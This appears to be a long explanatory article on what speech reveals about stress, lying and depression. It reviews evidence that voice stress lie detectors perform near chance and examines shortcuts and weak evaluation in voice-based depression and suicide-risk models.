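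Pitch is a weaker sign of mental load than of stress. It rose in six of the ten load studies that measured it, and loudness rose in three of the five that measured it. The other two loudness studies used a Stroop task, in which the meaning of a colour word conflicts with the colour of its letters, and found no significant change in pitch or loudness. Schewski and colleagues suggest that mental effort involves less of the bodily arousal that tightens the larynx than stress does.

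One older experiment tried to separate mental effort from stress by showing people either logical problems or pictures of diseased and injured bodies. Neither consistently changed average pitch. The effects varied with the speaker's sex and their usual way of coping with anxiety, such as denying it.

### What the transcript leaves out

A system that works from a transcript may never receive the speaker's hesitations. Many speech recognisers are designed to produce readable text and are trained on human transcripts that omit fillers and false starts. A caller who says "I, um, I can, I can probably pay on Friday" may be transcribed as saying "I can probably pay on Friday", which keeps the uncertainty in "probably" but loses the signs that the caller struggled to say it.

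Common ways of scoring speech recognisers also give developers little reason to keep fillers. OpenAI's scoring procedure for Whisper removes "um", "uh" and similar sounds from both the system's transcript and the correct one before counting errors, so dropping them does not raise the error rate. This makes sense for subtitles or meeting notes, but a buyer cannot tell from a low error rate whether the transcripts include hesitations.

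Developers can use a speech recogniser that transcribes every sound, or record when each word starts so that a later program can find the silences. They can also feed the audio directly to a model, as audio language models do. Whisper's encoder, for example, processes an "um" even if the transcript omits it. Whether a voice product has access to hesitations therefore depends on how its developers built it, and a user cannot tell from the conversation.

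## Can a voice reveal a lie?

Since the 1970s, companies have sold devices that supposedly detect lies from the voice, mostly to police and security agencies. The best known in the United States is the Computer Voice Stress Analyzer (CVSA), which a private Florida company called the National Institute for Truth Verification (NITV) has sold since 1988. A rival product, Layered Voice Analysis (LVA), comes from the Israeli company Nemesysco.

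The main attraction of voice lie detectors is convenience. A polygraph, the older kind, needs sensors on the body to record breathing, heart rate and sweating, and a test takes several hours. A voice device needs only a recording, so an examiner can use it on a phone call or an old tape. In *Stress and Deception in Speech*, Harnsberger, Hollien and colleagues (2009) point out that a working device could also monitor people without their knowledge.

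The Computer Voice Stress Analyzer (CVSA) relies on three assumptions: that lying causes stress, that stress changes a tiny tremor in the muscles that produce the voice, and that the device can detect the change. The result is meaningful only if all three hold. If, for illustration, 70 per cent of liars became stressed, the tremor changed in 70 per cent of stressed people, and the device detected 70 per cent of those changes, it would pick up only about 34 per cent of liars. It would also flag some truthful people who were nervous for another reason.

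### Does lying cause stress?

Liars often have reason to be tense, since they may be caught. Harnsberger and colleagues accept that stress accompanies most lies but list exceptions, such as lies told by people with sociopathic conditions or by people who have taken drugs that dull stress. Small lies that carry no penalty may cause hardly any stress.

Stress in honest people is a bigger problem. An innocent man may be terrified when police question him about a murder. In *Assessing the Validity of Voice Stress Analysis Tools in a Jail Setting* (2007), Damphousse, Pointon and colleagues wrote that they knew of no published research showing that voice software could distinguish the stress of lying from other stress.

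Polygraph examiners try to account for an innocent person's nervousness by asking control questions designed to worry that person. A strong reaction to a question about the crime counts against the suspect only if it exceeds the reaction to the control question. This compares suspects with their own baseline, but it works only if the control questions disturb an innocent person more than being accused of the crime does.

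### Is there a tremor in the voice?

The idea of the tremor comes from research on limbs. When a healthy person tenses an arm, the muscle contracts in a faint rhythm, about 8 to 12 times a second. Makers of voice stress devices assume that the larynx muscles do the same and that stress suppresses the rhythm.

The CVSA charts a short piece of speech, such as "yes" or "no". *Evaluation of the NITV CVSA*, by Hollien, Harnsberger and colleagues, describes how the company's training manual interprets the chart. According to the manual, a roughly triangular outline means the speaker is relaxed, and a rectangular one, which examiners call "blocking", means the tremor has gone and the speaker is under stress. The manual does not define what the chart's vertical axis measures.

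In 1981 two speech researchers, Thomas Shipp and Krzysztof Izdebski, looked for the tremor by inserting fine wire electrodes into two muscles of a young man's larynx. They also recorded his biceps to check that their equipment could detect a tremor. The biceps showed a clear rhythm at 9 beats a second while he held his arm bent, but the larynx muscles showed no regular rhythm between 1 and 20 beats a second while he held a vowel. The American Polygraph Association's *Special Edition* (2002) reprints their paper.

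Shipp and Izdebski analysed one-second recordings from only one man. They could not analyse his conversational speech because his muscle activity changed too quickly. The experiment doesn't prove that no one has such a tremor, but if electrodes inside the muscle cannot isolate a tremor during ordinary speech, a microphone is unlikely to do so. An earlier study had reported a tremor of 10 to 20 beats a second, but it used electrodes on the skin of the neck, which also pick up other muscles.

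Hollien and colleagues doubt that a tremor would matter even if it existed. The many small muscles of the larynx and throat keep switching between working together and working against each other, so a faint rhythm in them would hardly affect the flow of air. Short answers also leave very little time to measure a tremor. At 10 beats a second, a one-syllable answer lasting 0.4 seconds would contain only four beats.

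Nemesysco's LVA does not rely on the tremor. The company says it can detect many states, including stress, mental effort, anxiety and physical attraction. Its training materials describe "8000 mathematical algorithms" applied to "129 voice frequencies". Speech scientists Harnsberger and colleagues could not work out from this what the device measures. Outsiders can therefore test how well LVA performs but not whether its theory is right.

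### Early tests

The CVSA's best-known predecessor was the Psychological Stress Evaluator (PSE), which was based on the same theory and sold by a Virginia company. In 1973, the psychologist Gordon Barland presented two experiments with the PSE, both of which are in the American Polygraph Association's collection.

In one experiment with the Psychological Stress Evaluator (PSE), 16 people each lied about which of several numbers they had picked. The analyst identified the right number from the voice charts for one of the 16, when guessing would have found about three. In another experiment, Barland recorded 14 criminal suspects while they took a polygraph test. The voice charts were inconclusive for six of them and matched the polygraph result for the other eight. But the polygraph examiner had concluded that all 14 were lying, so a device that labelled everyone a liar would have matched every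 time. With no truthful suspects, the experiment could not show how often the PSE would flag an honest person as lying.

Barland suggested that the voice changes only once stress passes a certain level. Brian Lynch and Donald Henry tested the PSE on 43 students, who read ten words aloud, some of them taboo, and rated the taboo words as more disturbing. Twelve analysts, two of them trained, tried to identify the taboo words from the charts and did no better than chance. Afterward, the PSE's inventors argued, much as Barland had, that the device works only within limits of arousal that nobody has yet defined. Until those limits are defined, a maker can explain away any failure by saying that the speakers weren't stressed enough.

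### Lies under the threat of electric shock

Hollien and colleagues, at the University of Florida, met this objection by making people measurably stressed. They recruited volunteers with strong views on subjects like gun control or religion. In one condition, the volunteers had to argue convincingly against their own beliefs, thinking that friends or peers would see and hear them. In another, they did this under threat of the strongest electric shocks they could tolerate. The team also recorded truthful statements under threat of shock, and truths and lies told without stress, to separate the effects of stress from those of lying.

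The researchers monitored skin conductance and pulse throughout, and the volunteers filled in two questionnaires about how anxious they felt. Of the 78 volunteers, the researchers kept 48 whose overall stress had more than doubled. This selection favoured the devices because it excluded people who had stayed fairly calm.

Each passage contained a sentence that would fit any topic, such as one saying that the speaker had thought about the position for a long time. Examiners received only material from these sentences, so they could not identify lies from the content. They also did not know which condition the volunteer had spoken in. For the CVSA, the team chose single syllables from moments when measured arousal peaked, as long as the recording was clear enough.

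Two Florida scientists with the maker's certificate and three experienced examiners whom NITV supplied judged the CVSA charts. Harnsberger and colleagues later used the same recordings to test LVA, again with two certified scientists and with two instructors whom the maker had chosen. The laboratory rows below compare highly stressed lies with unstressed truths, which should have been the easiest comparison:

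| Device and recordings | Who judged | Lies flagged | Truths flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVSA, laboratory | Florida scientists | 64% | 62% | 51% |
| CVSA, laboratory | Maker's examiners | 65% | 70% | 47.5% |
| LVA, laboratory | Florida scientists | 50% | 60% | 45% |
| LVA, laboratory | Maker's instructors | 52% | 40% | 56% |
| CVSA, military interrogation | Florida scientists | 23% | 41% | 41% |
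| CVSA, military interrogation | Maker's examiners | 19% | 45% | 37% |

Using the CVSA, the maker's examiners labelled most recordings deceptive, including 65 per cent of the lies and 70 per cent of the calm, truthful statements. Five phoneticians who had only brief instructions and judged only the shapes on the charts got similar results.

The LVA instructors scored 56 per cent, the highest of the 14 comparisons of stress or deception that Harnsberger and colleagues reported. Most of the others were at or below chance, so this result could easily be luck. LVA also gives a score for emotional stress, and its manual sets 35 as the threshold for stress. The average score was 36 for unstressed speech and 34 for stressed speech.

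The military recordings came from trainees on a survival course who were learning to resist interrogation. They had orders to lie about parts of their training and faced punishment if their interrogators noticed. When they lied, their hearts typically beat 140 to 170 times a minute, compared with about 50 at rest. Yet the CVSA examiners flagged more truths than lies. The test included only 56 one-word answers. Some of the truthful answers came from university staff, whom the team recorded in a quiet laboratory before adding background noise. Differences between the recordings might explain why the scores fell below chance.

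The volunteers may have been less frightened than a suspect in a police station, which might explain why the devices missed lies but not why they raised false alarms. The devices flagged between 40 and 70 per cent of the calm truths, and a device that responds only to intense stress should have flagged almost none of them.

### Arrestees and urine tests

Damphousse and colleagues ran a more realistic test in the Oklahoma County jail. They interviewed 319 randomly selected men who had been arrested within the previous 24 hours. Each man answered questions about recent use of marijuana, cocaine, heroin, methamphetamine and PCP, then gave a urine sample. About two-thirds tested positive for at least one drug. The companies behind the CVSA and LVA had both approved the questions, and the researchers used the CVSA in one period and LVA in another.

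Here the men chose whether to lie about something illegal, and a laboratory could check their answers with urine tests. These tests are imperfect, since a drug may remain detectable for longer or shorter than the period in the question, but they are a much better standard than an investigator's opinion that a suspect was lying.

Averaged over the five drugs, the devices caught 15 per cent of the lies and wrongly flagged 8.5 per cent of the truthful answers. LVA caught 21 per cent of the lies and the CVSA 8 per cent. The National Institute of Justice (2008), the research arm of the US Justice Department, which funded the study, puts overall accuracy at about 50 per cent, no better than chance. The two averages give a balanced accuracy of 53 per cent.

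The comparison between the devices is unreliable because the averages give every drug equal weight, although hardly any of the men had used heroin. Counting each lie once reverses the ranking. Interviewers using the CVSA caught 16 of 81 lies (20 per cent), and those using LVA caught 10 of 67 (15 per cent). The CVSA also flagged more truthful answers as lies, 10 per cent compared with 5 per cent for LVA.

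In these totals, the interviewers flagged lies more often than truths, but the makers' own experts did not when they interpreted the output independently. Their CVSA expert flagged 19 per cent of lies and 27 per cent of truthful answers, and gave no verdict on about half the recordings because of problems with the sound. The LVA experts flagged 4 per cent of lies and 7 per cent of truthful answers. The interviewers had only a week's training with the devices, and they may have done better because they had also met the men and heard what they said, rather than because the devices work. Hollien and colleagues similarly suggest that police success with the CVSA may come from the interrogator's skill.

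The jail study also shows how a poor device can have an impressive score. The interviewers' CVSA verdicts were right for 83 per cent of the answers, but 90 per cent of the answers were truthful, so believing every man would have been more accurate. With LVA, 87 per cent of the verdicts were right, compared with 91 per cent for believing everyone.

### Why a useless device can make people more honest

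The men in the jail study lied less than researchers expected. Damphousse and colleagues compared them with men surveyed in the same jail in 2003 without a voice device. Among men who tested positive for a drug, 40 per cent (49 of 122) had denied recent drug use in the earlier survey, compared with 14 per cent (30 of 215) when the device was present.

People answer more honestly when they think someone can check what they say, which psychologists call the bogus pipeline effect. The device can have this effect without working, because a person decides whether to lie before it analyses anything. The interviewers told the men that a computer program would detect deceptive answers. If the men believed this, the program could have made them more honest even if it couldn't detect lies.

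The size of the drop is uncertain because the researchers did not assign men at random to be interviewed with or without the device. The two groups entered the jail about three years apart, and the earlier group's interview took 20 minutes instead of five, which may have made some of those men less cooperative. The share who lied fell from 33 to 11 per cent among marijuana users but only from 52 to 46 per cent among cocaine users.

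Both groups knew they would have to give a urine sample, so the men in the earlier survey lied even though a test would soon expose them. Perhaps a machine that assesses each answer immediately is more intimidating than a later laboratory test. The National Institute of Justice warns that the effect may fade as people learn how inaccurate the devices are.

### When the device accuses an innocent person

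The false belief that a voice can reveal a lie can also harm people who tell the truth. Walker's *A Guilty Voice* recounts the case of Michael Crowe, whose 12-year-old sister Stephanie was stabbed to death in California. Detectives questioned him in the middle of the night with a Computer Voice Stress Analyzer (CVSA). They asked whether it was Thursday and whether he had taken Stephanie's life, then told him he had failed the second question. Any grieving brother would probably find that question more stressful than the one about Thursday.

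Crowe later said he began to think the machine might be right because the police had told him it could read his subconscious feelings. He doubted his own memory and said he guessed he had done it. He was one of three people who alleged that hours of questioning with the device had led them to confess falsely to the murder.

The CVSA can have this effect even if no American court accepts its results. Courts generally exclude the results, but they may admit a confession that a suspect makes after hearing that he has failed. An appeals court in New Jersey upheld such a confession in 2007. It noted that the man had signed a consent form, that the police had not invented the result, and that prosecutors had not tried to use the result itself at trial.

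California's prisons used the device on people who had even less power to refuse. In 2017 a prisoner named Raymond Whitall accused guards of beating him. The lieutenant investigating the complaint found that Whitall's injuries did not fit the guards' account. Whitall then agreed to a CVSA test, with a written assurance that it would not affect the inquiry. The examiner decided that he had answered five questions truthfully and lied on the sixth, about whether he had hit staff with his cane, and investigators closed the inquiry.

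Lawyers for other prisoners found that the same prison tested prisoners but not the guards they accused. It dismissed complaints if the prisoner refused the test, and sometimes even if the device indicated that the prisoner was telling the truth. The state's prison inspectors wrote that, under this approach, a prisoner's statement had no value as evidence unless a machine had confirmed it.

### What the makers reply

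NITV has made conflicting claims about the CVSA. In a 2002 court filing connected with the Crowe case, its director swore that the device "is not capable of lie detection". He said that it measured "brain stress activity" and that police should use it only to guide investigations. But in 2018, according to Police Magazine, the company launched a new version as a "truth verification system" and said that no countermeasures could defeat the CVSA. A 2023 press release distributed by PR Newswire called it the most widely used lie detection device in American law enforcement.

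NITV's website lists ten studies or summaries in support of the CVSA. Walker reports that most are decades old, did not test lie detection directly or were not peer-reviewed. A 2012 study that NITV calls the first peer-reviewed one appeared in a journal published by Ukraine's Ministry of Justice. One of its two authors directed an association of CVSA examiners that belongs to NITV.

NITV also says that polygraph examiners are behind the criticism. Polygraph examiners do compete with the CVSA, and their association published the collection that includes the early experiments. But the main trials came from other people. A Pentagon agency paid for the Florida experiments, and the Justice Department paid for the jail study. In 2003 the National Research Council, which advises the US government, identified major deficiencies in the polygraph but found little or no scientific basis for using the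 CVSA or similar devices instead.

A spokesperson's other argument was that more than 3,000 police agencies would not depend on a device that was no better than chance. Agencies might do so, because officers rarely learn which of their verdicts were wrong. If a suspect fails the test and confesses, the device seems to have worked. If he fails and doesn't confess, the officers may conclude that he is a stubborn liar.

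### Still on sale

Police forces continue to buy the CVSA. In July 2025 the city council of Kirkwood, Missouri, approved $8,995 for one, according to Citizen Portal's *Council approves $8,995 purchase of computerized voice stress analyzer for police* (2025). Walker (2025) reports that NITV's website listed more than 2,700 police agencies as users, 270 of them in California, but the company would not give reporters a list of clients. The San Francisco Chronicle identified 26 Californian agencies that mentioned the device in job advertisements or other materials, but seven told the newspaper that they no longer used it or never had.

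Many agencies use the Computer Voice Stress Analyzer (CVSA) to vet job applicants. California's prison system gave applicants 4,706 CVSA tests between 2021 and early 2023 before dropping the practice. Since 2023 its rules have allowed the device only when staff assess a possible threat, and a spokesperson has said the prison system is moving to end that use too. Tulare County's probation department and California's state parks department both said they do not reject applicants because of a CVSA result, so the test may add little except pressure on applicants to admit things.

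The American military stopped using the Computer Voice Stress Analyzer in interrogations in the mid-2000s because of doubts about its reliability, but the Pentagon has remained interested in the idea. Sternstein (2026), in *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?*, reports that in July 2026 the department was preparing AI tools to estimate trustworthiness from text, voices and faces. By October, officials were saying some of this AI was not part of their current overhaul of polygraph interviews.

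### Are there better cues?

Poor results from the CVSA and LVA do not rule out a better device. One alternative theory is that lying takes more mental effort than telling the truth, because a liar has to invent details and keep the story consistent. *Vocal Analysis Software for Security Screening* lists the expected signs as slower answers, more "um"s and more speech errors. Because the theory does not depend on fear, it might also apply to calm liars. But people hesitate for many innocent reasons, and a liar who has rehearsed may speak more fluently than an honest person trying to remember.

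A 2003 review by the psychologist Bella DePaulo and others combined research on 158 possible cues to lying, including words, gestures and features of the voice. Most had little or no connection with lying. Pitch was one exception, but liars' voices were only about a fifth of a standard deviation higher on average, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.56.

In a 2006 analysis, Siegfried Sporer and Barbara Schwandt combined studies of nine speech behaviours. When they gave larger studies more weight, only two behaviours were reliably linked with lying. Averages like these can hide stronger effects in particular situations, such as when a lie has serious consequences, but someone using a detector rarely knows in advance which situation a speaker is in.

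Police in the United States have nonetheless learned to listen for such cues. Tracy Harpster, a former deputy police chief in Ohio, teaches officers and prosecutors to judge whether people who report a death to the emergency services are guilty of it. The method uses tone of voice, pauses, word choice and grammar. According to Walker, the FBI's behavioural analysts tested Harpster's indicators on a sample of emergency calls and found that they were inconsistent and that many pointed in the opposite direction from the original research. The analysts warned against using the method to bring criminal charges.

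Prosecutors in Missouri used Russell Faria's emergency call against him after he found his wife stabbed to death. At his trial in 2013, a supervisor of emergency dispatchers suggested to the jury that the distress in his call was fake. Four people testified that he had been with them that evening, but the jury convicted him. He spent three and a half years in prison before a second trial cleared him. Someone who finds a body may be incoherent, unnaturally calm or unable to answer a simple question, and a listener who already suspects the caller can interpret any of these as a sign of guilt.

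### Can software combine weak cues?

Machine learning could in principle do better than any single cue by combining several. With independent cues of equal strength, the difference between liars and honest speakers grows with the square root of the number of cues. Nine independent cues as strong as pitch would therefore triple the difference found for pitch alone and raise the AUC from 0.56 to about 0.67. Real cues would add less, because they partly overlap. A tense speaker, for example, may speak at a higher pitch, more loudly and faster. Most of the nine speech behaviours that Sporer and Schwandt examined also lacked a reliable link with lying.

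Speech encoders might find signs of lying that researchers haven't thought of. But they might also learn to recognise the speakers, as the sleepiness systems may have done, or learn how people lie in one game or interview. A convincing test would therefore involve training the system on one collection of recordings and testing it on another, with different speakers and a different reason to lie.

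The winner of a 2025 challenge in automatic deception detection reached 62 per cent accuracy. If half the clips in the test were lies, that is clearly better than guessing, but if 60 per cent were, labelling every clip a lie would have been almost as accurate.

Unlike earlier systems, an audio language model can follow what a speaker says and notice when two parts of a story conflict. That evidence comes from the words, so a transcript would reveal it just as well. Detecting lies from tone is as difficult as before, because research has found no vocal sign that occurs only in liars. A model asked whether a caller is lying could still give a confident, fluent answer, and people might believe it as readily as the men in the jail believed the voice device.

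## Can a voice reveal depression or suicidal risk?

Depression lasts much longer than a stressful interview or the effects of a short night. Clinicians diagnose it only after symptoms have persisted for at least two weeks, according to *Diagnostic accuracy of deep learning using speech samples in depression* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024). So researchers can record a person on several days and average out the effects of a bad night or a noisy room. But a depressed person may sound lively in any single recording.

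There is reason to expect some trace of depression in the voice, because the illness can slow movement and thought, and speaking needs both. Wiley, Schwoebel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Domain Transfer of Depression Voice Biomarkers Depends on the Outcome Instrument*, list the usual signs as slower speech, longer pauses, flatter pitch, and more jitter and shimmer. All of these have other causes too, such as tiredness, a hard question or a cold.

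### What counts as depressed

Most studies take their labels from a questionnaire. The most common is the PHQ-8, which asks about eight symptoms, including poor sleep, tiredness and loss of interest. People score each symptom from 0 to 3, and researchers usually count a total of 10 or more as depression. People who score 9 and 10 therefore get opposite labels, though they may feel much the same. Maran, Braquehais and colleagues (2025) reviewed 105 studies in *Performance of Automatic Speech Analysis in Detecting Depression*. Of these, 51 used the PHQ-8 or the PHQ-9, which adds a question about suicidal thoughts. Far fewer used a clinical interview.

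Judged against clinicians' interviews, the PHQ-9 correctly identifies about 85 per cent of people with depression and 85 per cent of people without it, according to pooled research cited by Wiley and colleagues. The interviews are also an imperfect standard, as Maran and colleagues note that clinicians agreed poorly about major depression in field trials of the American diagnostic manual.

Two questionnaires can also disagree about the same person. Wiley and colleagues gave pregnant women the PHQ-8 and a modified version of the Edinburgh scale, which clinicians use around childbirth. The women answered both in one session, yet the kappa between the two yes-or-no results was only 0.41, so no voice model could fully match both.

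### Good averages from weak studies

Reviewers usually report sensitivity, the share of depressed people a system flags, and specificity, the share of other people it clears. Many studies try several models, so Maran and colleagues pooled the best and worst results separately. The best results averaged 84 per cent sensitivity and 83 per cent specificity, and the worst averaged 63 and 60 per cent. Guessing would give two figures that add up to 100 per cent.

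When researchers try many versions and report the best one, its result is partly luck, so accuracy for new patients is probably lower than the upper pair of figures. Maran and colleagues judged almost half the studies to have a high risk of bias in at least one respect. Only 23 of the 105 studies analyzed everyone who had enrolled.

Liu and colleagues pooled eight studies of deep learning and found similar figures, 82 per cent sensitivity and 85 per cent specificity. But they included only the most accurate study for each collection of recordings. Sixteen of the studies they reviewed used the same American collection, DAIC-WOZ, with accuracy ranging from 54 to 97 per cent, and only the 97 per cent result went into the average.

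Models that analyse only words achieve comparable scores. *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning* (Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) pooled studies of written and spoken language and found an accuracy of 80 per cent. Balanced accuracy averaged 71 per cent in the studies that reported it.

### Recognising the speaker

DAIC-WOZ contains one interview with each of 189 people, 56 of whom scored as depressed. Researchers often cut the interviews into short segments to get more training examples. If they split these segments at random, the same person ends up in both the training and test data, which lets a model recognise the speaker instead of detecting depression.

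Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, measured how much a model's accuracy changes when it is tested on people whose voices were in its training data. They trained models on two sets of 5,117 segments and tested both on the same 714 segments from 38 people. The first training set contained none of those people, while the second included 714 segments from other parts of the same 38 interviews. One model built on wav2vec 2.0 was right 58.7 per cent of the time after training on the first set and 97.7 per cent after training on the second. The best of the 12 results on new speakers was 70.3 per cent, about what a model would score by calling everyone healthy in a group with the collection's overall mix of depressed and healthy people.

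The researchers also penalised features that revealed who was speaking, to discourage the models from relying on identity. With this penalty, the same wav2vec model reached 62.4 per cent on new speakers, so removing the speaker's identity did not uncover a strong signal of depression.

Yeh and colleagues compare the second set-up to a clinic that already has a patient's earlier recordings. The shortcut could do harm there, because a model that recognises a patient's voice and repeats her old diagnosis would still label her as depressed after she had recovered.

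Mixing speakers is common enough to distort the field's results. *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks* (Ishikawa and Duke, 2026) cites a review of 66 studies in which at least six had this flaw and another 16 gave too little detail to tell. *Layer-wise Cross-Lingual Depression Detection from Speech* (2026) reports that the same mistake raised F1 by 0.23 in a Chinese dataset of 52 speakers.

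### Sex, microphones and small samples

A model can still use shortcuts when its training and test speakers are different people. Maran and colleagues report that DAIC-WOZ has about five depressed women for every eight who are not, but only two depressed men for every seven who are not. With equal numbers of men and women, a rule that called every woman depressed and every man healthy would have a balanced accuracy of about 60 per cent. Sex is very easy to hear, so a model could learn this rule and appear to detect depression. Reporting results for men and women separately would expose the problem.

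Recording conditions can also reveal which group a speaker belongs to. Using only 20 acoustic features, Wiley and colleagues' software distinguished their own online recordings from DAIC-WOZ interviews with an AUC of 0.89. The speakers and tasks differed as well as the equipment, so the microphone was not the only clue. But if a hospital records patients in its clinic and healthy volunteers record themselves at home, a model can separate the two groups without detecting any sign of illness.

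Small test sets make it hard to tell which system is better. E-DAIC, an extended version of DAIC-WOZ, has an official test set of 56 people. Ishikawa and Duke compared 96 models on it. The model that ranked first in cross-validation on the other participants ranked 20th on the official test, and the model that ranked first on the official test had ranked 41st in cross-validation. When they repeatedly resampled the 56 people, the top model on the official test stayed first only 32 per cent of the time.

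They also reproduced two published systems, one for Chinese and one for Italian, that scored about 0.95 on the collections their developers had used. Both did much worse on other collections.

### The interviewer's questions

In the DAIC-WOZ interviews, an animated character called Ellie questions each participant. A hidden person controls what Ellie says, choosing from 191 set phrases, which should make the interviews more alike. In their 2024 paper *DAIC-WOZ*, Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues trained one model to detect depression from only the participants' answers and another from only Ellie's side of the conversation. The model trained on Ellie's side did better, with a macro-F1 of 0.88 against 0.85.

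This happened because Ellie's questions depend on the answers. If a participant says that a doctor has diagnosed depression, Ellie asks how long ago and whether the person still goes to therapy. The model learned to rely on these follow-up questions, which mostly come in the second half of the interview. Another model trained only on the first half of Ellie's side scored 0.60, compared with 0.84 for one trained on the second half. Burdisso and colleagues then deliberately exploited the flaw by combining both sides of the interview and reached 0.90, the highest score anyone had reported from the text of these interviews.

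In a follow-up paper, *When Consistency Becomes Bias* (2026), Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues found the same problem in E-DAIC and in the Italian collection, where a model using only the interviewer's words scored 0.98. The shortcut did not always work on held-out test data. On the DAIC-WOZ test set, one type of model scored 0.53 when trained on Ellie's words and 0.68 when trained on participants' words. The other type scored only 0.59 on the test set even when trained on participants' words, down from 0.85 on the development data.

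These experiments used transcripts, but an audio model can make the same mistake if the recording includes the interviewer. Even with the interviewer removed, scores may depend on what the participant is talking about. Ishikawa and Duke compared parts of each interview that had a lot of talk about symptoms with parts that had little. The scores of text models rose sharply where people discussed their symptoms, while those of audio models hardly changed. A text model may therefore work much like a questionnaire, detecting mentions of sleeplessness or despair, and it would miss a person who avoids the subject. The steadier audio scores could reflect a lasting condition, or simply that the same person is speaking throughout.

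### Suicidal risk in teenagers

Software for detecting suicidal risk has had one large public test, at the Interspeech conference in 2025. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2025) describe it in *The 1st SpeechWellness Challenge*. The organisers recorded 600 pupils aged 10 to 18 from 47 schools in the Chinese city of Yunfu. Trained interviewers judged who was currently at risk using the suicide section of MINI-KID, a standard psychiatric interview, and the organisers selected 300 pupils judged at risk and 300 judged not at risk.

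Each pupil did three things: answered a question about coping with extreme distress, read an Aesop fable aloud and described a picture of a facial expression. To protect the pupils, the organisers changed the timbre of their voices but kept the rhythm and prosody. Teams sent in 186 entries, and the organisers scored them on 100 pupils whose labels they kept secret. With equal numbers in both groups, guessing would be right half the time. These are some of the results:

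| System | What it used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' simple baseline | 88 hand-made voice measurements | 0.51 |
| Winning team's audio-only version | Three speech encoders | 0.54 |
| Organisers' stronger baseline | Speech encoder and transcript | 0.61 |
| Transcript-only entry | Large language models | 0.68 |
| Winning entry | Speech encoders, transcript and a large language model | 0.74 |

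*In-context learning capabilities of Large Language Models to detect suicide risk* (Roquefort, Ducorroy and Riad, 2025) describes the transcript-only entry, which took third and fourth places. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Spontaneous Speech-Based Suicide Risk Detection* (Gao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning entry. Its audio-only version scored 0.71 on the development data but only 0.54 on the test, and adding the words raised the test score by 20 points. The winning entry beat the transcript-only one by just six pupils, which could easily be luck, so it is unclear whether sound helped at all.

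Altering the voices may have removed useful information, but probably not much, because the stronger baseline scored 0.60 on the original recordings and 0.61 on the altered ones. On the fable, where every pupil read the same words, the two baselines scored 0.48 and 0.54.

The models could again have used sex as a shortcut. In the teams' 500 training and development recordings, girls made up 189 of the 250 pupils at risk and 157 of the 250 others. Calling every girl at risk and every boy safe would be right 56 per cent of the time, more often than the winners' audio-only version was on the test. Luck also affected the scores. If 186 teams had each guessed independently, the luckiest would probably have scored about 0.64. Only 14 actual entries scored above 0.61. The winning score of 0.74 is too high to be pure chance.

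Most of the winners' improvement came from what pupils said about coping with distress. Gao and colleagues had the language model DeepSeek-R1 check each answer for signs such as self-harm, conflict with parents, support from friends and exercise, and gave its judgments extra weight. These are sensible signs to check, but the method depends on teenagers being open about their feelings, as does the interview that supplied the labels. A pupil who hid suicidal thoughts from the interviewer would be labelled safe, and a system that missed those thoughts would be scored as correct.

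The labels describe risk at the time of the interview. Wu and colleagues warn that the results are not predictions of future suicidal behaviour.

### A product meets new patients

Kintsugi, a company in Berkeley, California, built a tool that estimates depression from a short sample of speech. Its largest published study, *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool* (Mazur, Costantino and colleagues, 2025), tested the tool on more than 14,000 adults in the United States and Canada. Mazur and colleagues report that it identified 71 per cent of people with moderate to severe depression and correctly cleared 74 per cent of the others. It also marked 20 per cent of cases as uncertain and recommended that a clinician evaluate them. Kintsugi had full control of the data.

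Wiley and colleagues independently tested a model that Kintsugi had trained on calls from about 35,000 people and released after the test. Without any adjustment, the model reached an AUC of about 0.71 on the DAIC-WOZ and E-DAIC collections. This result is more convincing than most higher scores on those collections because the speakers and the kind of conversation were new to the model. It did about equally well on men and women, so it was not just inferring depression from the speaker's sex.

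The model performed worse on 136 pregnant women. Its AUC was 0.51 against the PHQ-8, about chance, but 0.645 against the modified Edinburgh scale for the same women and recordings. Wiley and colleagues suggest that pregnancy itself disturbs sleep, appetite and energy, which count as symptoms on the PHQ-8, whereas the Edinburgh scale focuses more on feelings. The model's scores were most closely related to how often women reported crying. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance and had changed the Edinburgh scale's answer options, so the explanation needs another test.

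The kind of speech seemed to matter too. The AUC was 0.65 when women talked about their pregnancy and 0.54 when they read a set passage, although the margins of error overlap. In the research on everyday mood, free speech was also more informative than fixed sentences. Kintsugi's model is built on Whisper, so it may be responding partly to what the women said.

### Regulation

A company may need De Novo authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new kind of diagnostic tool in the United States. This route is for devices with no close equivalent on the market. Kintsugi began discussing it with the agency in 2022. The company then planned a study of 1,000 people to compare its tool with clinicians' diagnoses from a structured interview, according to DecenTrialz's *Study Evaluating the Kintsugi Voice Device for Detecting Moderate to Severe Depression* (2025). This design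 was better than most because it was prospective and did not use a questionnaire to determine who had depression.

In February 2026 Kintsugi announced that it was closing its commercial business because it could not get authorisation in time, according to AI Directory (2026). The company says it had spent $30 million. In slides for the FDA, it argues that authorisation takes start-ups years and millions of dollars, and that payment for approved tools is slow to follow.

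The closure does not show that the tool failed its clinical test. But judging by the FDA's published examples, no depression product had set a regulatory precedent for others by mid-2026. In the summary of a committee meeting, the FDA gave aids for assessing ADHD and diagnosing autism as examples of authorised tools. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) lists only two AI devices that received De Novo authorisation between April and June 2026, for neurological classification and burn wounds.

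### Should clinics use it for screening?

The best argument for voice screening is that many people with depression never get assessed. Mazur and colleagues cite an estimate that only 4 per cent of American primary care patients are screened. Maran and colleagues' review reports that wealthy countries have about nine psychiatrists per 100,000 people, while poorer ones may have as few as one per ten million. A phone can record speech cheaply and far from any clinic. Some patients also play down their symptoms. *Layer-wise Cross-Lingual Depression Detection from Speech* argues that missing a patient is worse than raising a false alarm that a clinician then checks.

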